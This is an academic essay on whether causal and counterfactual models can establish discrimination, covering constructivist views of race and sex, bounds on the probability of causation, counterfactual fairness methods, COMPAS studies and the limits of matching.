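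Kohler-Hausmann thinks the debate about manipulation misses the real problem, which is what race is. As a social constructivist, she holds that races are categories created by slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law, and that they consist of social relations and meanings. Skin colour marks who belongs to a category but does not make it what it is. She compares isolating the effect of race to isolating the effect on a country of being Germany rather than Uruguay. If we hold history, institutions, language and culture fixed, "being Germany" no longer refers to anything.

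Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object that causal models assume modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism, which we could change while leaving the others alone. Their example is a diagram that links being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass, believing in the resurrection and accepting the infallibility of the pope. If the diagram were modular, we could send all Catholics to synagogue on Saturdays instead without changing what being Catholic is or its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this absurd because Sunday Mass is part of what Catholicism is, just as both hydrogen atoms are part of what makes a molecule water. They call such a relation constitutive rather than causal.

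They apply the same reasoning to Berkeley. A diagram with an arrow from sex to choice of department treats sex as a bodily trait separate from the expectation that mathematics is for men. They regard that expectation as part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. If we removed the arrow to isolate the direct effect of sex on admission, we would measure the effect of something other than sex as we know it.

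This argument is stronger for whole categories than for individuals. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a particular Catholic can stop going to Mass and remain a Catholic. Leavitt also considers race socially constructed, but argues that membership depends on actual or presumed descent, which can stay fixed while a person's neighbourhood or record varies. A white man arrested in Brownsville is unusual there but still white. We can therefore ask how a prosecutor would treat him, even if we could not move every white New Yorker to Brownsville without changing what people associate with being white.

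### What the same record means in two files

In a later paper, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) extended their objection to perceived race. They argue that a prosecutor who sees Daniel as Black also has expectations about him, including that Black men run a higher risk of arrest, and reads his lack of arrests in light of them. A clean record is then surprising in Daniel's file and ordinary in a white man's, and the reverse is true of an arrest in Brownsville. Matching the two files on arrests therefore makes them differ in how surprising the record is.

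The usual formula for the effect of perceived race on the charging decision Y is the average of

Y(b, x) − Y(w, x),

where b and w are the two perceptions and x is everything else in the file. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace it with the average of

Y(b, bx) − Y(w, wx),

where bx is the record as the prosecutor understands it when it belongs to a Black person, and wx is the same record when it belongs to a white person. They cite psychological research in support. A 1996 study by Kunda and Thagard found that people are more likely to consider a push violent if the person pushing is Black. In 2011, Freeman and colleagues found that people more often classified a person as white when the person wore high-status clothes.

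Such findings suggest that changing only the name on a file probably changes more than one thing in the reader's mind. The experiment is still useful. If we randomly assign names to otherwise identical files and prosecutors charge the men with Black names more often, the names caused the difference, whatever associations they prompted. The objection is to calling the result the effect of race alone, or to concluding from equal charging rates that race played no part.

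### Taking race apart

In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed treating race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood. A researcher picks one that is relevant and can vary, such as the name on a job application, and can then run an ordinary experiment without changing anyone's race. But this approach does not measure the effect of race as a whole, because an experiment on names does not measure the effect of neighbourhood.

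Kohler-Hausmann also doubts that a stick, such as a name, keeps its properties when separated from the rest of the bundle. Mossé and colleagues give an example: if researchers flooded a city with applications from men called Jamal, employers might change their view of how common the name is among Black people. Mossé and colleagues suggest that the worry is more serious for sweeping policies than for small experiments, which seems right because a few hundred extra CVs would hardly change what a name means to employers.

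In a related proposal from 2022, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger treats names and similar cues as signals that are effects of race rather than parts of it. An experimenter can then change the signal without changing race. Mossé and colleagues reply that this works only if every trait that might belong to race, including schooling and social position, counts as a signal. Race would then consist of little more than appearance and ancestry, the view constructivists reject.

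### Race at a higher level of description

Mossé and colleagues try to keep both the constructivist view and the claim that race is a cause. Their example is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson object because the object is crimson, and also because it is red. But we can't put crimson and red into one model as separate causes, because nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade. Mossé and colleagues therefore use two models, one for shades and one for broad colours, and a rule, called an alignment, that assigns each shade to a colour.

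The colour model is a good summary of the shade model if it is causally consistent with it. To check this, we can change crimson to cyan and see what the bird does, then change red to blue in the colour model and see whether the result is the same. The results must match for every pair of shades. Modularity has to hold within each model, but not between them.

Race would correspond to red, and a person's appearance, ancestry, name, education and social relations would correspond to the shades. Mossé and colleagues apply this to a well-known experiment in which fictitious applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more interview invitations than those with Black-sounding names. Changing the name on a CV is one of the specific changes that correspond to a change of race, so the experiment can reveal an effect of race even if race consists partly of names.

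This depends on causal consistency, which is far less certain for race than for the bird. Changing the university on a CV from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, would also change the applicant's most likely race. Suppose that changing the name from Greg to Jamal lowered the chance of an interview by 3 percentage points, and changing Harvard to Howard lowered it by 10. Race would then have no single effect, and somebody would have to decide how to combine the two numbers. Mossé and colleagues accept that this decision depends partly on why discrimination is wrong. They think the question of whether race is consistent enough to be a useful cause is largely empirical, and they do not claim to have answered it.

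Their account shows that a constructivist can call race a cause without contradiction. It does not determine which man Ana should be compared with, because many different men correspond to the value "man", including some who earn 38 and some who earn 43.

The US Supreme Court faced this difficulty in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which concerned a man fired for being gay. The Court's test for sex discrimination was to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and found discrimination, while the dissenting judges compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have been fired. Robin Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and a third author argued that both sides mistakenly treated sex as a biological trait separable from the social norms attached to it.

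Mossé and colleagues offer a model that includes those norms. In it, gender has four values, because men and women may each conform to expectations or not. Having a same-sex partner counts as not conforming. The employer would have kept a man who conformed, so under this model the dismissal is gender discrimination. The dissenting judges would reject the model, since they held that sexual orientation is distinct from sex. The formal framework shows where the two sides disagree, but it does not determine which model a court should adopt.

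### Would he still be the same person?

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) consider the claim that Nora, a Latina applicant rejected by a university, would have got in if she had not been Latina. They ask what race must be for the same Nora to have had a different one. If there are no races, as sceptics hold, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construction that we keep as a concept to fight injustice, Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that it can vary apart from that purpose. The remaining view is that race is a biological attribute, which they consider scientifically outdated.

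Those who conclude from constructivism that race cannot vary do so too quickly, since Mossé and colleagues describe in detail how it could. But it remains a question whether someone whose race was different would still be the same person. A structural causal model identifies a person with her background factors U, which must exclude anything her race influences. Kohler-Hausmann says that living as a black man has shaped every aspect of the comedian Eddie Murphy since his birth. If so, an accurate model of his life would leave very little in U that anyone would recognise as him.

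Ana's equation avoids the problem by putting her training and experience into U. We can recognise the man who earns 43 as Ana only because the model assumes that sex did not affect these large parts of her life. If we let sex affect them too, the man in the comparison may have little in common with her except his value of U.

This objection may not defeat a legal claim, because Britain's Equality Act does not require the comparator to be a male version of the claimant. It is a more serious problem for anyone who claims that a model shows what would have happened to Ana herself.

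Kasirzadeh and Smart also discuss an older philosophical approach that judges a counterfactual by what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours. They think similarity is too vague for this. Most people would agree that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Yet a world where he pressed it and the mechanism failed would be much more like ours than a devastated one. In Nora's case, we have to decide which similarities matter, and people with different views of society will decide differently. Kasirzadeh and Smart therefore want designers to state which view of race they have adopted, whom they consulted, and what they lose by turning race into a variable.

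### Objections to modelling and objections to matching

Alvarez and Ruggieri think critics of counterfactual reasoning have overlooked that a properly specified causal model has an advantage over matching because it lets a complainant's other traits change along with the protected attribute. This is a fair answer to Kasirzadeh and Smart, who describe counterfactual fairness as assuming that a person's other traits stay the same.

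It does not answer the objection about modularity. To calculate that Ana would earn 43, we have to treat sex and salary as separate things with an arrow between them. A critic who considers lower pay part of what it is to be a woman in our society would reject that arrow, and would also reject holding salary fixed while changing sex. The constructivist objection therefore applies to both methods, though at different steps.

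Holland's objection and the question about the same person mainly affect modelling. We can reframe matching as a question about the bank's perception, but we cannot do this with a model of how sex shaped Ana's career. The argument that identical files mean different things mainly affects matching. A loan officer might consider a salary of 38 good for a woman and modest for a man, so two applicants with equal salaries would not look equal to him. This cannot happen at Ana's first bank, whose rule uses only salary, so the finding that the bank treats women and men with equal salaries alike still holds.

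### Discrimination without an isolated cause

Kohler-Hausmann's alternative starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of a thick ethical concept, a word such as "chivalry" that both describes and evaluates an action. She defines discrimination as an action or practice that acts on or reproduces an aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. To apply the definition, we need an account of what the category consists of and a moral theory of what is fair given that account.

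Kohler-Hausmann explains the difference with a 1984 television sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes out in New York. A shop assistant gives him a newspaper for free, though he would have had to pay as a black man. She agrees that this counterfactual is true but denies that it makes the gift discriminatory. If the assistant gave free newspapers to people with freckles, a similar counterfactual would be true, but we would merely think him odd. Favouring white customers is different because of what being white has meant in American history.

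The same reasoning changes how we judge the prosecutor. In 2022, Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when the alleged offences, prior arrests and other recorded facts were the same. They took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this conclusion depends on assuming that people with equal records deserve equal treatment. Someone might instead think that prosecutors should allow for the heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, so that a clean record counts for more in Daniel's favour. By that standard, charging white arrestees more often than Black arrestees with the same record would not discriminate against white people, and charging both at the same rate might be unfair to Daniel.

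Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that comparing records cannot show which similarities deserve equal treatment, but their account still needs comparisons. If the shop assistant gave everyone a free newspaper, nobody could say that he gave one to Murphy for being white, whatever whiteness means. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that experiments with matched testers can provide evidence of discrimination, and disputes only why they do. She deliberately leaves the moral theory open, so her definition cannot be used to decide Daniel's case until somebody supplies that theory.

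Mossé and colleagues argue that the critics' account is itself causal but concerns a different change. They borrow an example from Dembroff's paper, in which Oona is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. We can ask whether she would be allowed to watch it if she were an adult, or if society had different norms for children. For Ana, the second kind of question is whether she would have got the loan as a woman in a society that did not pay women less. This avoids the puzzle about a male Ana, but it changes everyone else's circumstances too.

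The answers can differ even under Ana's equation. Suppose that there are as many women as men, and that employers in the fairer society spend the same total on wages, so that everyone earns 37.5 + U. Ana would earn 40.5 and get her loan, as she would if she were a man. A woman who now earns 36 would also get the loan if she were a man, but in the fairer society she would earn 38.5 and the bank would refuse her.

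## Whether one person's counterfactual can be known from data

Suppose Ana and a bank agree on which of her traits should stay fixed and what it means to change her sex. They want to know how the bank would have responded to the same application if it had believed she was a man. The bank made only one decision about her, and even unlimited records of other applications may not be enough to determine the answer.

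### Two banks with identical records

North Bank and South Bank each approve half of the women and half of the men with a certain profile. Each bank has two loan officers and assigns every application to one of them at random. At North Bank, one officer approves everyone with this profile and the other refuses everyone. At South Bank, one officer approves all the women with this profile and refuses all the men, while the other does the reverse.

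Loftus and colleagues describe an extreme case in which everyone would get the opposite decision if they had the other attribute, and South Bank is a version of it. At North Bank, sex makes no difference to anyone's decision. Yet the two banks' records look the same if they contain only each applicant's profile, sex and decision.

An experiment would not tell the two banks apart. If researchers sent in applications and randomly gave each one a male or a female name, each bank would refuse about half of them under either kind of name. A larger experiment would only measure these refusal rates more precisely. A bank that sent some applications to North Bank's officers and the rest to South Bank's would produce the same results. The share of refused women who lost a loan because of their sex could therefore be anything from none to all.

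Other information could distinguish the two banks. Records that named the officer would reveal South Bank's practice. If a computer program made the decisions, an auditor could enter each application under both sexes. But if a person made the decisions and there is no record of what influenced them, the two banks remain indistinguishable.

### Bounds on the share

What Ana wants to know is the probability that her sex made the difference, given that the bank refused her. With A = 1 for women and Y = 1 for approval, this is

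P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0).

Kusner and colleagues recommend this quantity for investigating past decisions and call it the probability of sufficiency. Statisticians who study lawsuits over drugs usually call it the probability of necessity or the probability of causation.

Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) show in *The Probability of Causation* how to put limits on it, using a table with one unknown entry. Suppose a bank refuses 60% of the women and 40% of the men with Ana's profile. If unconfoundedness holds, it would also have refused 40% of these women as men. Take 100 of the women, and let x be the number whom the bank refused but would have approved as men. The totals then determine the other entries:

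| | Refused as men | Approved as men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused as women | 60 − x | x | 60 |
| Approved as women | x − 20 | 60 − x | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

No entry can be negative, so x is at least 20 and at most 60. Between one third and all of the 60 refused women would therefore have got the loan as men. If r₁ is the refusal rate for women and r₀ the rate for men, the general limits are

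max(0, 1 − r₀/r₁) ≤ share ≤ min(1, (1 − r₀)/r₁).

When both rates are 50%, the limits are 0 and 1, as with North Bank and South Bank. More data of the same kind cannot narrow the range, because every value in it is consistent with these refusal rates. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) calls such uncertainty irreducible, even with the best possible data on how a cause affects groups.

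The range shrinks to a single value if we assume that being a man never hurts an applicant. The entry x − 20 counts women whom the bank approved but would have refused as men, so under this assumption it is zero, x is 20, and the share is exactly one third. Tian and Pearl prove the general result in *Probabilities of Causation* and remark that people who calculate such shares rarely state the assumption. This strong assumption fails at South Bank, and at any bank where one officer is prejudiced against women and another against men.

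### More likely than not

Civil courts usually decide on the balance of probabilities, so a claimant must show that her account is more likely than not. The lower limit, 1 − r₀/r₁, exceeds one half only when the refusal rate for women is more than twice the rate for men. A federal court in California applied a similar rule in 2004, in litigation over silicone breast implants, when it required evidence that implants at least doubled the risk of the plaintiff's disease (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025, *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*).

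In the example, the women's refusal rate is only 1.5 times the men's, so the records do not show that a refused woman probably lost her loan because of her sex. A ratio below two does not disprove this either, as Dawid and colleagues warn. If being a man never hurts an applicant, however, the probability that her sex caused the refusal is one third, and the bank should win on this test. Without this assumption about individuals, which nobody can check from the refusal rates, the case is undecided.

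The upper limit can give a bank or an employer a real defence. Suppose an employer rejects 90% of the women and 70% of the men with a certain profile. Only 30 of every 100 women would have got the job as men, and the employer rejected 90, so sex made the difference to at most a third of the rejected women, even though men are three times as likely to be hired. Most of the rejected women would have failed anyway because the job is hard to get. A rule based only on the ratio of rejection rates, here about 1.3, cannot distinguish this case from one where the data leave open whether sex made the difference to most of the rejected women.

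Recorded details can narrow the range. Zhang, Wang and Miao prove that the tightest limits come from calculating them separately for each value of the extra covariates and then averaging, and they give a numerical example. We can apply its numbers to a bank where two officers each handle half of the applications, assigned at random:

| | Women refused | Men refused |
|---|---|---|
| First officer | 40% | 10% |
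| Second officer | 10% | 80% |

Overall, the bank refused 25% of the women and 45% of the men. If the data don't show which officer decided each application, women seem to have the advantage, and the lower limit on the share of refused women who would have got the loan as men is zero. But the first officer refused women four times as often as men, so at least three quarters of the women he refused would have got the loan as men. He made four fifths of all the refusals of women, so the lower limit for all refused women is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

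A woman who knows which officer she had should use only that officer's rates. The lower limit on her probability is then 0.75 with the first officer and 0 with the second. Her probability depends on which facts about her case the analyst has, so it has no single value.

These limits are estimated from finite records. To calculate confidence intervals for them, Zhang, Wang and Miao assume that few people have profiles at which the cause makes almost no difference. That seems reasonable for a drug with a strong effect, but less so for a bank that may treat most applicants alike.

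Medical data can occasionally reveal more about one person's counterfactual. Dawid and colleagues combine a trial of aspirin for headaches with records of people who decided for themselves whether to take it. In their example, everybody who would have recovered without aspirin chose not to take it, so anyone who chose to take it and recovered did so because of it. The records help because people choose a treatment partly based on how they feel. A discrimination case lacks this kind of information, since people don't choose their sex based on how a loan officer will react.

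### Assuming that people keep their rank

To get a definite answer for one person, an analyst has to assume something about how that person's two outcomes are related. The additive equation for Ana's salary does this by giving her the same U in both worlds, which is the strongest of the three levels of assumption that Kusner and colleagues describe. *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weaker condition, that among people with the same covariates, whoever has the higher outcome in one world also has the higher outcome in the other.

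Suppose a bank charges women with a certain profile between 6% and 10% interest, and men with the same profile between 5% and 8%, with rates spread evenly across each range. A woman who pays 9% has a higher rate than three quarters of the women. If she would have held the same rank among the men, she would have paid 7.25%, so her sex cost her 1.75 percentage points. If the order were reversed, perhaps because the qualities that lower a man's rate raise a woman's, she would have paid 5.75%. The bank's records are consistent with both answers. Rank matching and transport maps require the same choice between assumptions when they pair people's covariates.

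Earlier methods required a person's background factors to stay the same and the outcome to always rise with them. Wu, Li and colleagues prove that their condition is slightly weaker, because the background factors may change as long as people stay in the same order. They estimate the counterfactual without first fitting a full causal model.

They tested the method on simulated people, for whom they knew both outcomes. With 40 covariates, its typical error in the individual effect was about 3.7, and all twelve rival methods had errors above 4.1. But they had designed the simulation to preserve ranks. On data from a programme for infants, again with simulated outcomes, the error for new individuals was 1.50, slightly worse than the best rival's 1.48. On real data from a job-training programme, nobody knows the second outcome, so they could check only averages and how well the predictions worked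 for choosing who gets training. On their measure of the risk of choosing badly, the method scored 0.11, against 0.15 for the best rivals. These results support the estimation method, but they can't show that real people keep their rank.

The condition also does not suit a yes-or-no decision. Wu, Li and colleagues extend it to outcomes with ties, but their version requires people who tie in one world to tie in the other. If a bank refuses 60% of the women and 40% of the men with a profile, some refused women would have got the loan as men and others may not have, which breaks the tie between them. With only two possible decisions, the condition can hold only if nobody's decision depends on sex, which is what is in dispute.

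A still weaker assumption is that no two people swap places, meaning that sex never helps one person and hurts another. Under this assumption, these refusal rates imply that one third of the refused women would have been approved as men, but we can't tell which women they are. For North Bank and South Bank, adopting this assumption means accepting North Bank's explanation without any evidence for it.

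### Limits on counterfactual fairness

So far we have held the applicant's profile fixed. If sex also influences her salary, as in counterfactual fairness, we also don't know what her salary would have been had she been a man. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, work out when records and a known causal graph are enough to calculate a person's counterfactual chance of approval. They assume that the background factors of different variables are independent, and show that the calculation then fails if and only if the profile includes a trait that sex influences and that in turn influences the prediction.

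Salary is such a trait. An analyst who leaves it out of Ana's profile can calculate the effect of sex, but only as an average over women with many different salaries. Including it makes the question about Ana, but the analyst then can't answer it from the records, because that requires knowing what women who earn 38 would earn as men, and no record contains both salaries.

Wu, Zhang and Wu therefore calculate the lowest and highest chance of approval a person could have in the counterfactual world, letting each trait that sex influences take any value. Suppose a bank approves men with Ana's credit history at rates from 50% for the lowest salaries to 80% for the highest. If sex does not influence credit history, her chance as a man lies between 50% and 80%. At her first bank, which looks only at salary, the limits are 0% and 100%, so the method gives no information. *PC-Fairness* (2019) extends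 the method to effects along chosen routes by searching for the largest and smallest effects possible under any model consistent with the data.

Often the graph itself is uncertain, because the data do not determine the direction of some arrows. Su, Tan and colleagues (2026) address this in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*. They sort the covariates into those that the attribute definitely influences, those it possibly influences and those it doesn't, and calculate limits that allow for every possibility in the middle group. Both studies used artificial data, so they could compare the limits with the truth. The table shows how much the chance of a favourable decision would change with a different attribute, for four profiles in each study's own dataset:

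| Profile | Known graph: limits | Truth | Partly known graph: limits | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 to 0.399 | 0.328 | 0.173 to 0.446 | 0.186 |
| 2 | 0.177 to 0.471 | 0.467 | −0.098 to 0.188 | −0.055 |
| 3 | −0.082 to 0.147 | −0.038 | −0.023 to 0.232 | 0.211 |
| 4 | 0.145 to 0.374 | 0.145 | −0.102 to 0.197 | 0.146 |

The limits contain the true effect in every case. With the known graph, they show the direction of the effect for three of the four profiles. With the partly known graph, they do so for only one. They include zero even for a profile where the true effect is 21 percentage points, so a complainant with that profile would have a good case but could not prove it by this method.

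Limits are more useful to a designer, who can choose a predictor whose worst case is acceptable. Su and colleagues built such predictors for three real datasets. On the Adult income records, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 75.3% and measured unfairness from 0.193 to 0.043. On criminal records from Florida, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 65.2% and unfairness from 0.232 to 0.048. The real causal graphs are unknown, so they measured unfairness against one drawn at random from the candidates.

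Wu, Zhang and Wu also tested the additive equations of Kusner and colleagues on artificial data with yes-or-no variables. For one of the four profiles, the supposedly fair classifier reversed the decision for everyone when the attribute changed. A classifier that used only traits the attribute does not influence was fair, as the theory predicts, but with logistic regression its accuracy was only 56.6%, compared with 62.5% for the method based on limits.

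### Florida court records under different graphs

The Florida records cover people whom COMPAS, a commercial program, had scored for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica published them in 2016 and reported that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) used the records in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*. Their method allows for hidden common causes and does not assume particular equations. It repeatedly draws causal models that could have produced the records, calculates the effect in each, and reports the range of the middle 95% of results.

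Black defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to have a high COMPAS score. Rho and colleagues attribute the whole difference to hidden common causes of race and the score, with a range of 23.5 to 27.7 points, and none of it to race itself. They conclude that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race. But the effect of race is zero by construction, not estimated from the data, because their graph has no route from race to the score. They used an algorithm to infer this graph from the data and then refined it with their own assumptions. The diagram in their introduction, however, has an arrow from race to prior record, since a biased judge may treat the same act more severely.

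They also describe the 25 points as the change in a person's score if that person had been Black. But their formula calculates the difference between the scores that two groups would have if everyone had the same race, which is not a change in any one person's score.

For sex, they report what would happen to a woman's chance of a high score if she were a man:

| Current charge | Prior offences | Change in the chance of a high score |
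|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour | two or fewer | 0.08 to 0.47 |
| Felony | two or fewer | −0.06 to 0.31 |
| Misdemeanour | more than two | −0.36 to 0.07 |
| Felony | more than two | −0.41 to −0.02 |

Only the first and last ranges exclude zero, and one is positive and the other negative. An average over all women could hide both effects. For age, Rho and colleagues report that being over 30 directly lowers the chance of a high score, but the range, −0.235 to 0.001, just includes zero. For people with more than two prior offences, the total effect of being over 30 was positive, between about 1 and 37 points depending on the charge.

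These 95% ranges are narrower than the true limits and depend on how the method draws its models. Given North Bank's records, it would draw some models like North Bank and some like South Bank, in proportions that no evidence determines. Rho and colleagues note that an analyst can instead report the most extreme results, which is safer in a dispute.

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) reached a very different result from the same court records in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*. They resampled the data 100 times, used an algorithm to find plausible graphs for each sample, and fitted a linear model to every graph. They assumed that race, age and sex may influence the other traits but not the reverse, which left 352 graphs. They tested three of their own classifiers, which forecast reoffending without race as an input. Changing white defendants to Black made between 26.5%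 and 42.2% of the favourable forecasts unfavourable, depending on the classifier. The widest of the three 95% ranges was only 24.5% to 29.1%.

If race influenced none of the classifiers' inputs, all these figures would be zero. Valério and colleagues assume no hidden common causes, whereas Rho and colleagues attribute the entire racial gap to them. Each study reports a narrow range for race that doesn't allow for the other study's assumption.

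An experiment with artificial data shows the same problem within one study. Valério and colleagues used their algorithm to find possible graphs of the links between an attribute and two covariates, then counted how often a logistic regression changed an unfavourable prediction when the attribute changed. With no prior assumptions, the average across the graphs was 20.5%, with a range of 0 to 60%. When they specified that the covariates could not influence the attribute, the average was 57.9%, with a range of 50% to 66.7%. When they instead ruled out any direct influence on the first covariate, it was 0.4%, with a range of 0 to 6.7%. The last two ranges don't overlap, so at least one of them is wrong. A narrow range shows only that the graphs give similar results, which can happen because they all contain the same mistake.

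### Several models at once

When experts disagree about the causal model, a designer can try to satisfy all of them, as Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) propose in *When Worlds Collide*. Exact fairness under every model is usually too strict a requirement. To satisfy both the expert who thinks being a woman lowers salaries by 5 and the one who thinks it lowers them by 1, a bank has to treat a woman who earns 38 like a man who earns 43 and also like a man who earns 39. It must therefore treat those two men alike, and by the same reasoning any two men whose salaries differ by 4. If it also never prefers a worse-paid man to a better-paid one, it has to treat all men alike, and therefore all women too.

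Russell and colleagues therefore allow a small difference. A predictor f passes if, under every model considered,

|f(actual traits) − f(counterfactual traits)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest tolerable change. If a model gives only probabilities for the counterfactual traits, the condition must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Their algorithm trains a predictor with a penalty for breaking the condition under any of the models.

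In the example, the bank could score men by their salary and women by their salary plus 3. Ana would score 41. The first expert thinks she would have scored 43 as a man, and the second thinks 39, so each sees a discrepancy of 2. With a cut-off of 40 she gets the loan, although the second expert believes she would not have got it as a man. Russell and colleagues tried the method on law school grades and on the Florida records, with two causal models for each, and found that predictions became less accurate as they tightened the tolerance.

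They reject averaging over models by their probability, because the result may be very unfair to somebody under one model or even all of them. That is sensible for a designer, but an investigator cannot compromise between models when judging a past decision. The two experts still disagree about whether Ana's first bank refused her because of her sex, and an honest report gives both answers and identifies the evidence about salaries that would decide between them.

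Experts who agree about every arrow in a causal graph can still overlook a hidden common cause. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) study this problem in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*. As Valério and colleagues describe it, the analysis keeps the graph fixed, varies how strongly the unrecorded background factors are related, and bounds the resulting unfairness. It serves the same purpose for causal models as Γ does for matched pairs.

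Suppose a bank considers savings as well as salary, and that among women an extra 1 in salary goes with an extra 0.5 in savings. If higher salaries cause all of the extra savings, Ana would have earned 5 more as a man and so had 2.5 more in savings. If half of the pattern exists because wealthy parents help people both to earn and to save, she would have had only 1.25 more. If all of it does, her savings would have been the same. An analyst can report whether the verdict changes anywhere between these cases, but can't tell from the records how much wealthy parents matter, and so has to argue for a plausible range.

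### What matching can tell a court about Ana

A matched estimate is an average over people whose records resemble the complainant's. If a bank refuses 60% of the women and 40% of the men with Ana's profile, and nothing unrecorded distorts the comparison, then being a woman raises the refusal rate for such people by 20 percentage points. It follows that at least a third of the refused women would have got the loan as men, but an expert cannot say whether Ana is one of them. *Causality and Association* (2007) makes the general point that evidence about risk in a population needs a further argument before it explains one person's outcome.

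Ana's second bank refused three of the four women most like her and one of the four men. Taken at face value, these rates mean the probability that her sex made the difference is at least two thirds, enough for the balance of probabilities. Eight people are far too few to rely on. With the same rates among 32 women and 32 men, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but the usual 95% lower confidence limit for the ratio of the two rates would be about 1.8, which corresponds to a probability of only 43%. Raising that probability above one half would take about 55 people on each side. A court may not insist on such a limit, since the civil standard is lower than the scientific one, but evidence that a bank discriminates is easier to get than evidence that it discriminated against a particular woman.

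One reply is that it is misguided to search for a hidden fact about Ana. Wu, Li and colleagues treat each person's counterfactual outcome as a fixed value, while Dawid and colleagues ask whether a counterfactual has a definite truth value. Suppose a loan officer's decision depends partly on his mood, and he refuses women like Ana 60% of the time and men like her 40% of the time. There may be no fact about what he would have decided if she had been a man, but he still treated her worse by giving her a smaller chance of a loan. On this view, a matched estimate describes her own treatment, provided that the records contain everything about her that mattered to him, which is a demanding condition. At South Bank, the average woman and the average man have the same chance, but the decision is certain once an application has reached an officer.

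In practice, a claimant does not have to prove her counterfactual at the start. Under the EU directive on sex equality at work, she needs only facts that shift the burden of proof to the employer. If an employer rejected 60% of the women and 40% of the men with the same qualifications and experience, that gap could be enough to shift the burden, even though the balance of probabilities would require the women's rejection rate to be double the men's. Asking the employer to explain is fair because it has the interview notes, knows who made the decision, and can say why it rejected this applicant.

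This reply helps only where the groups' rates differ. An employer that worked like South Bank would reject women and men with the same profile at the same rate. A woman it rejected who would have got the job as a man would therefore have no evidence from matching to take to court.

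## When recorded decisions can support the conclusion

When a bank refuses more women than men with the same recorded traits, the gap is evidence of discrimination only if the women and men did not differ in anything else that mattered to the bank. Bank files, personnel records and police forms often cannot establish this because the people who wrote them were not trying to test for discrimination.

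### What the file leaves out

An employer usually interviews applicants before choosing, but an analyst may have only the written applications. Suppose an employer hires 80% of those who interview well and 20% of the others, whatever their sex. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women with matching written applications interview well, the employer hires 56% of these men and 44% of these women. Matching on the applications therefore gives a gap of 12 percentage points, although the employer treated men and women who interviewed equally well the same. If the women had interviewed better than the men, leaving out the interviews could have hidden real discrimination.

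Adding the interview score to the file may not help, because the score is the employer's own judgement. An interviewer who gives women lower scores than men for the same answers has already discriminated, and matching on the score would hide this. A recording of the interview would be better evidence.

Errors in the recorded traits cause a similar problem. The example of Ana's first bank assumes that men earn 40 on average and women 35. Suppose the bank sees exact salaries but the analyst has only survey figures. If errors make up a quarter of the variation in those figures within each sex, women with a recorded salary of 38 actually earn about 37.3 on average, and men with the same recorded salary earn about 38.5. The bank would therefore refuse more of these women than men even if it ignored sex. If the bank had relied on the same faulty figures, the errors would not cause this problem.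 An analyst needs the information the decision-maker had, including any errors in it, to judge how the decision-maker responded to sex.

### Profiles found in only one group

A failure of overlap can leave much of a disparity unexamined. Suppose a company has these employees:

| Job | Men | Men's pay | Women | Women's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 20 | 100 | 0 | – |
| Technician | 80 | 50 | 80 | 45 |
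| Cleaner | 0 | – | 20 | 20 |

Men earn 60 on average and women 40. Matching on job compares only the technicians and finds a gap of 5.

In 2008, the economist Hugo Ñopo proposed a way to report the rest, which he applied to pay in Peru. He split the average gap into four parts:

gap = Δ₀ + Δ_X + Δ_M + Δ_F.

Δ₀ is the difference in pay between women and men with the same profile, which is 5 here. Δ_X comes from women and men having the shared profiles in different proportions, and is 0 here because technician is the only shared job. Δ_M comes from men whose profiles no woman has. Here these are the directors, who are a fifth of the men and earn 50 more than the other men, which adds 10. Δ_F comes from women whose profiles no man has. These are the cleaners, who are a fifth of the women and earn 25 less than the other women, which adds 5.

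Three quarters of the gap of 20 comes from jobs that only one sex holds. Some of that portion may be due to discrimination in promotion, but matching on job cannot show this. A regression would give a figure for what a female director would earn, but only by extrapolating beyond the people in the data. A cleaner who believes that the company underpays her because she is a woman would need to be compared with male cleaners at another company, or with men whose different work is of equal value.

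### Applicants who compete with each other

Khademi and colleagues consider it plausible in their setting that the decision about one person does not depend on the decisions about others. This assumption is less plausible when applicants compete for a fixed number of places. Leavitt raises the possibility that a prosecutor's response to one file depends on the other files that prosecutor reads.

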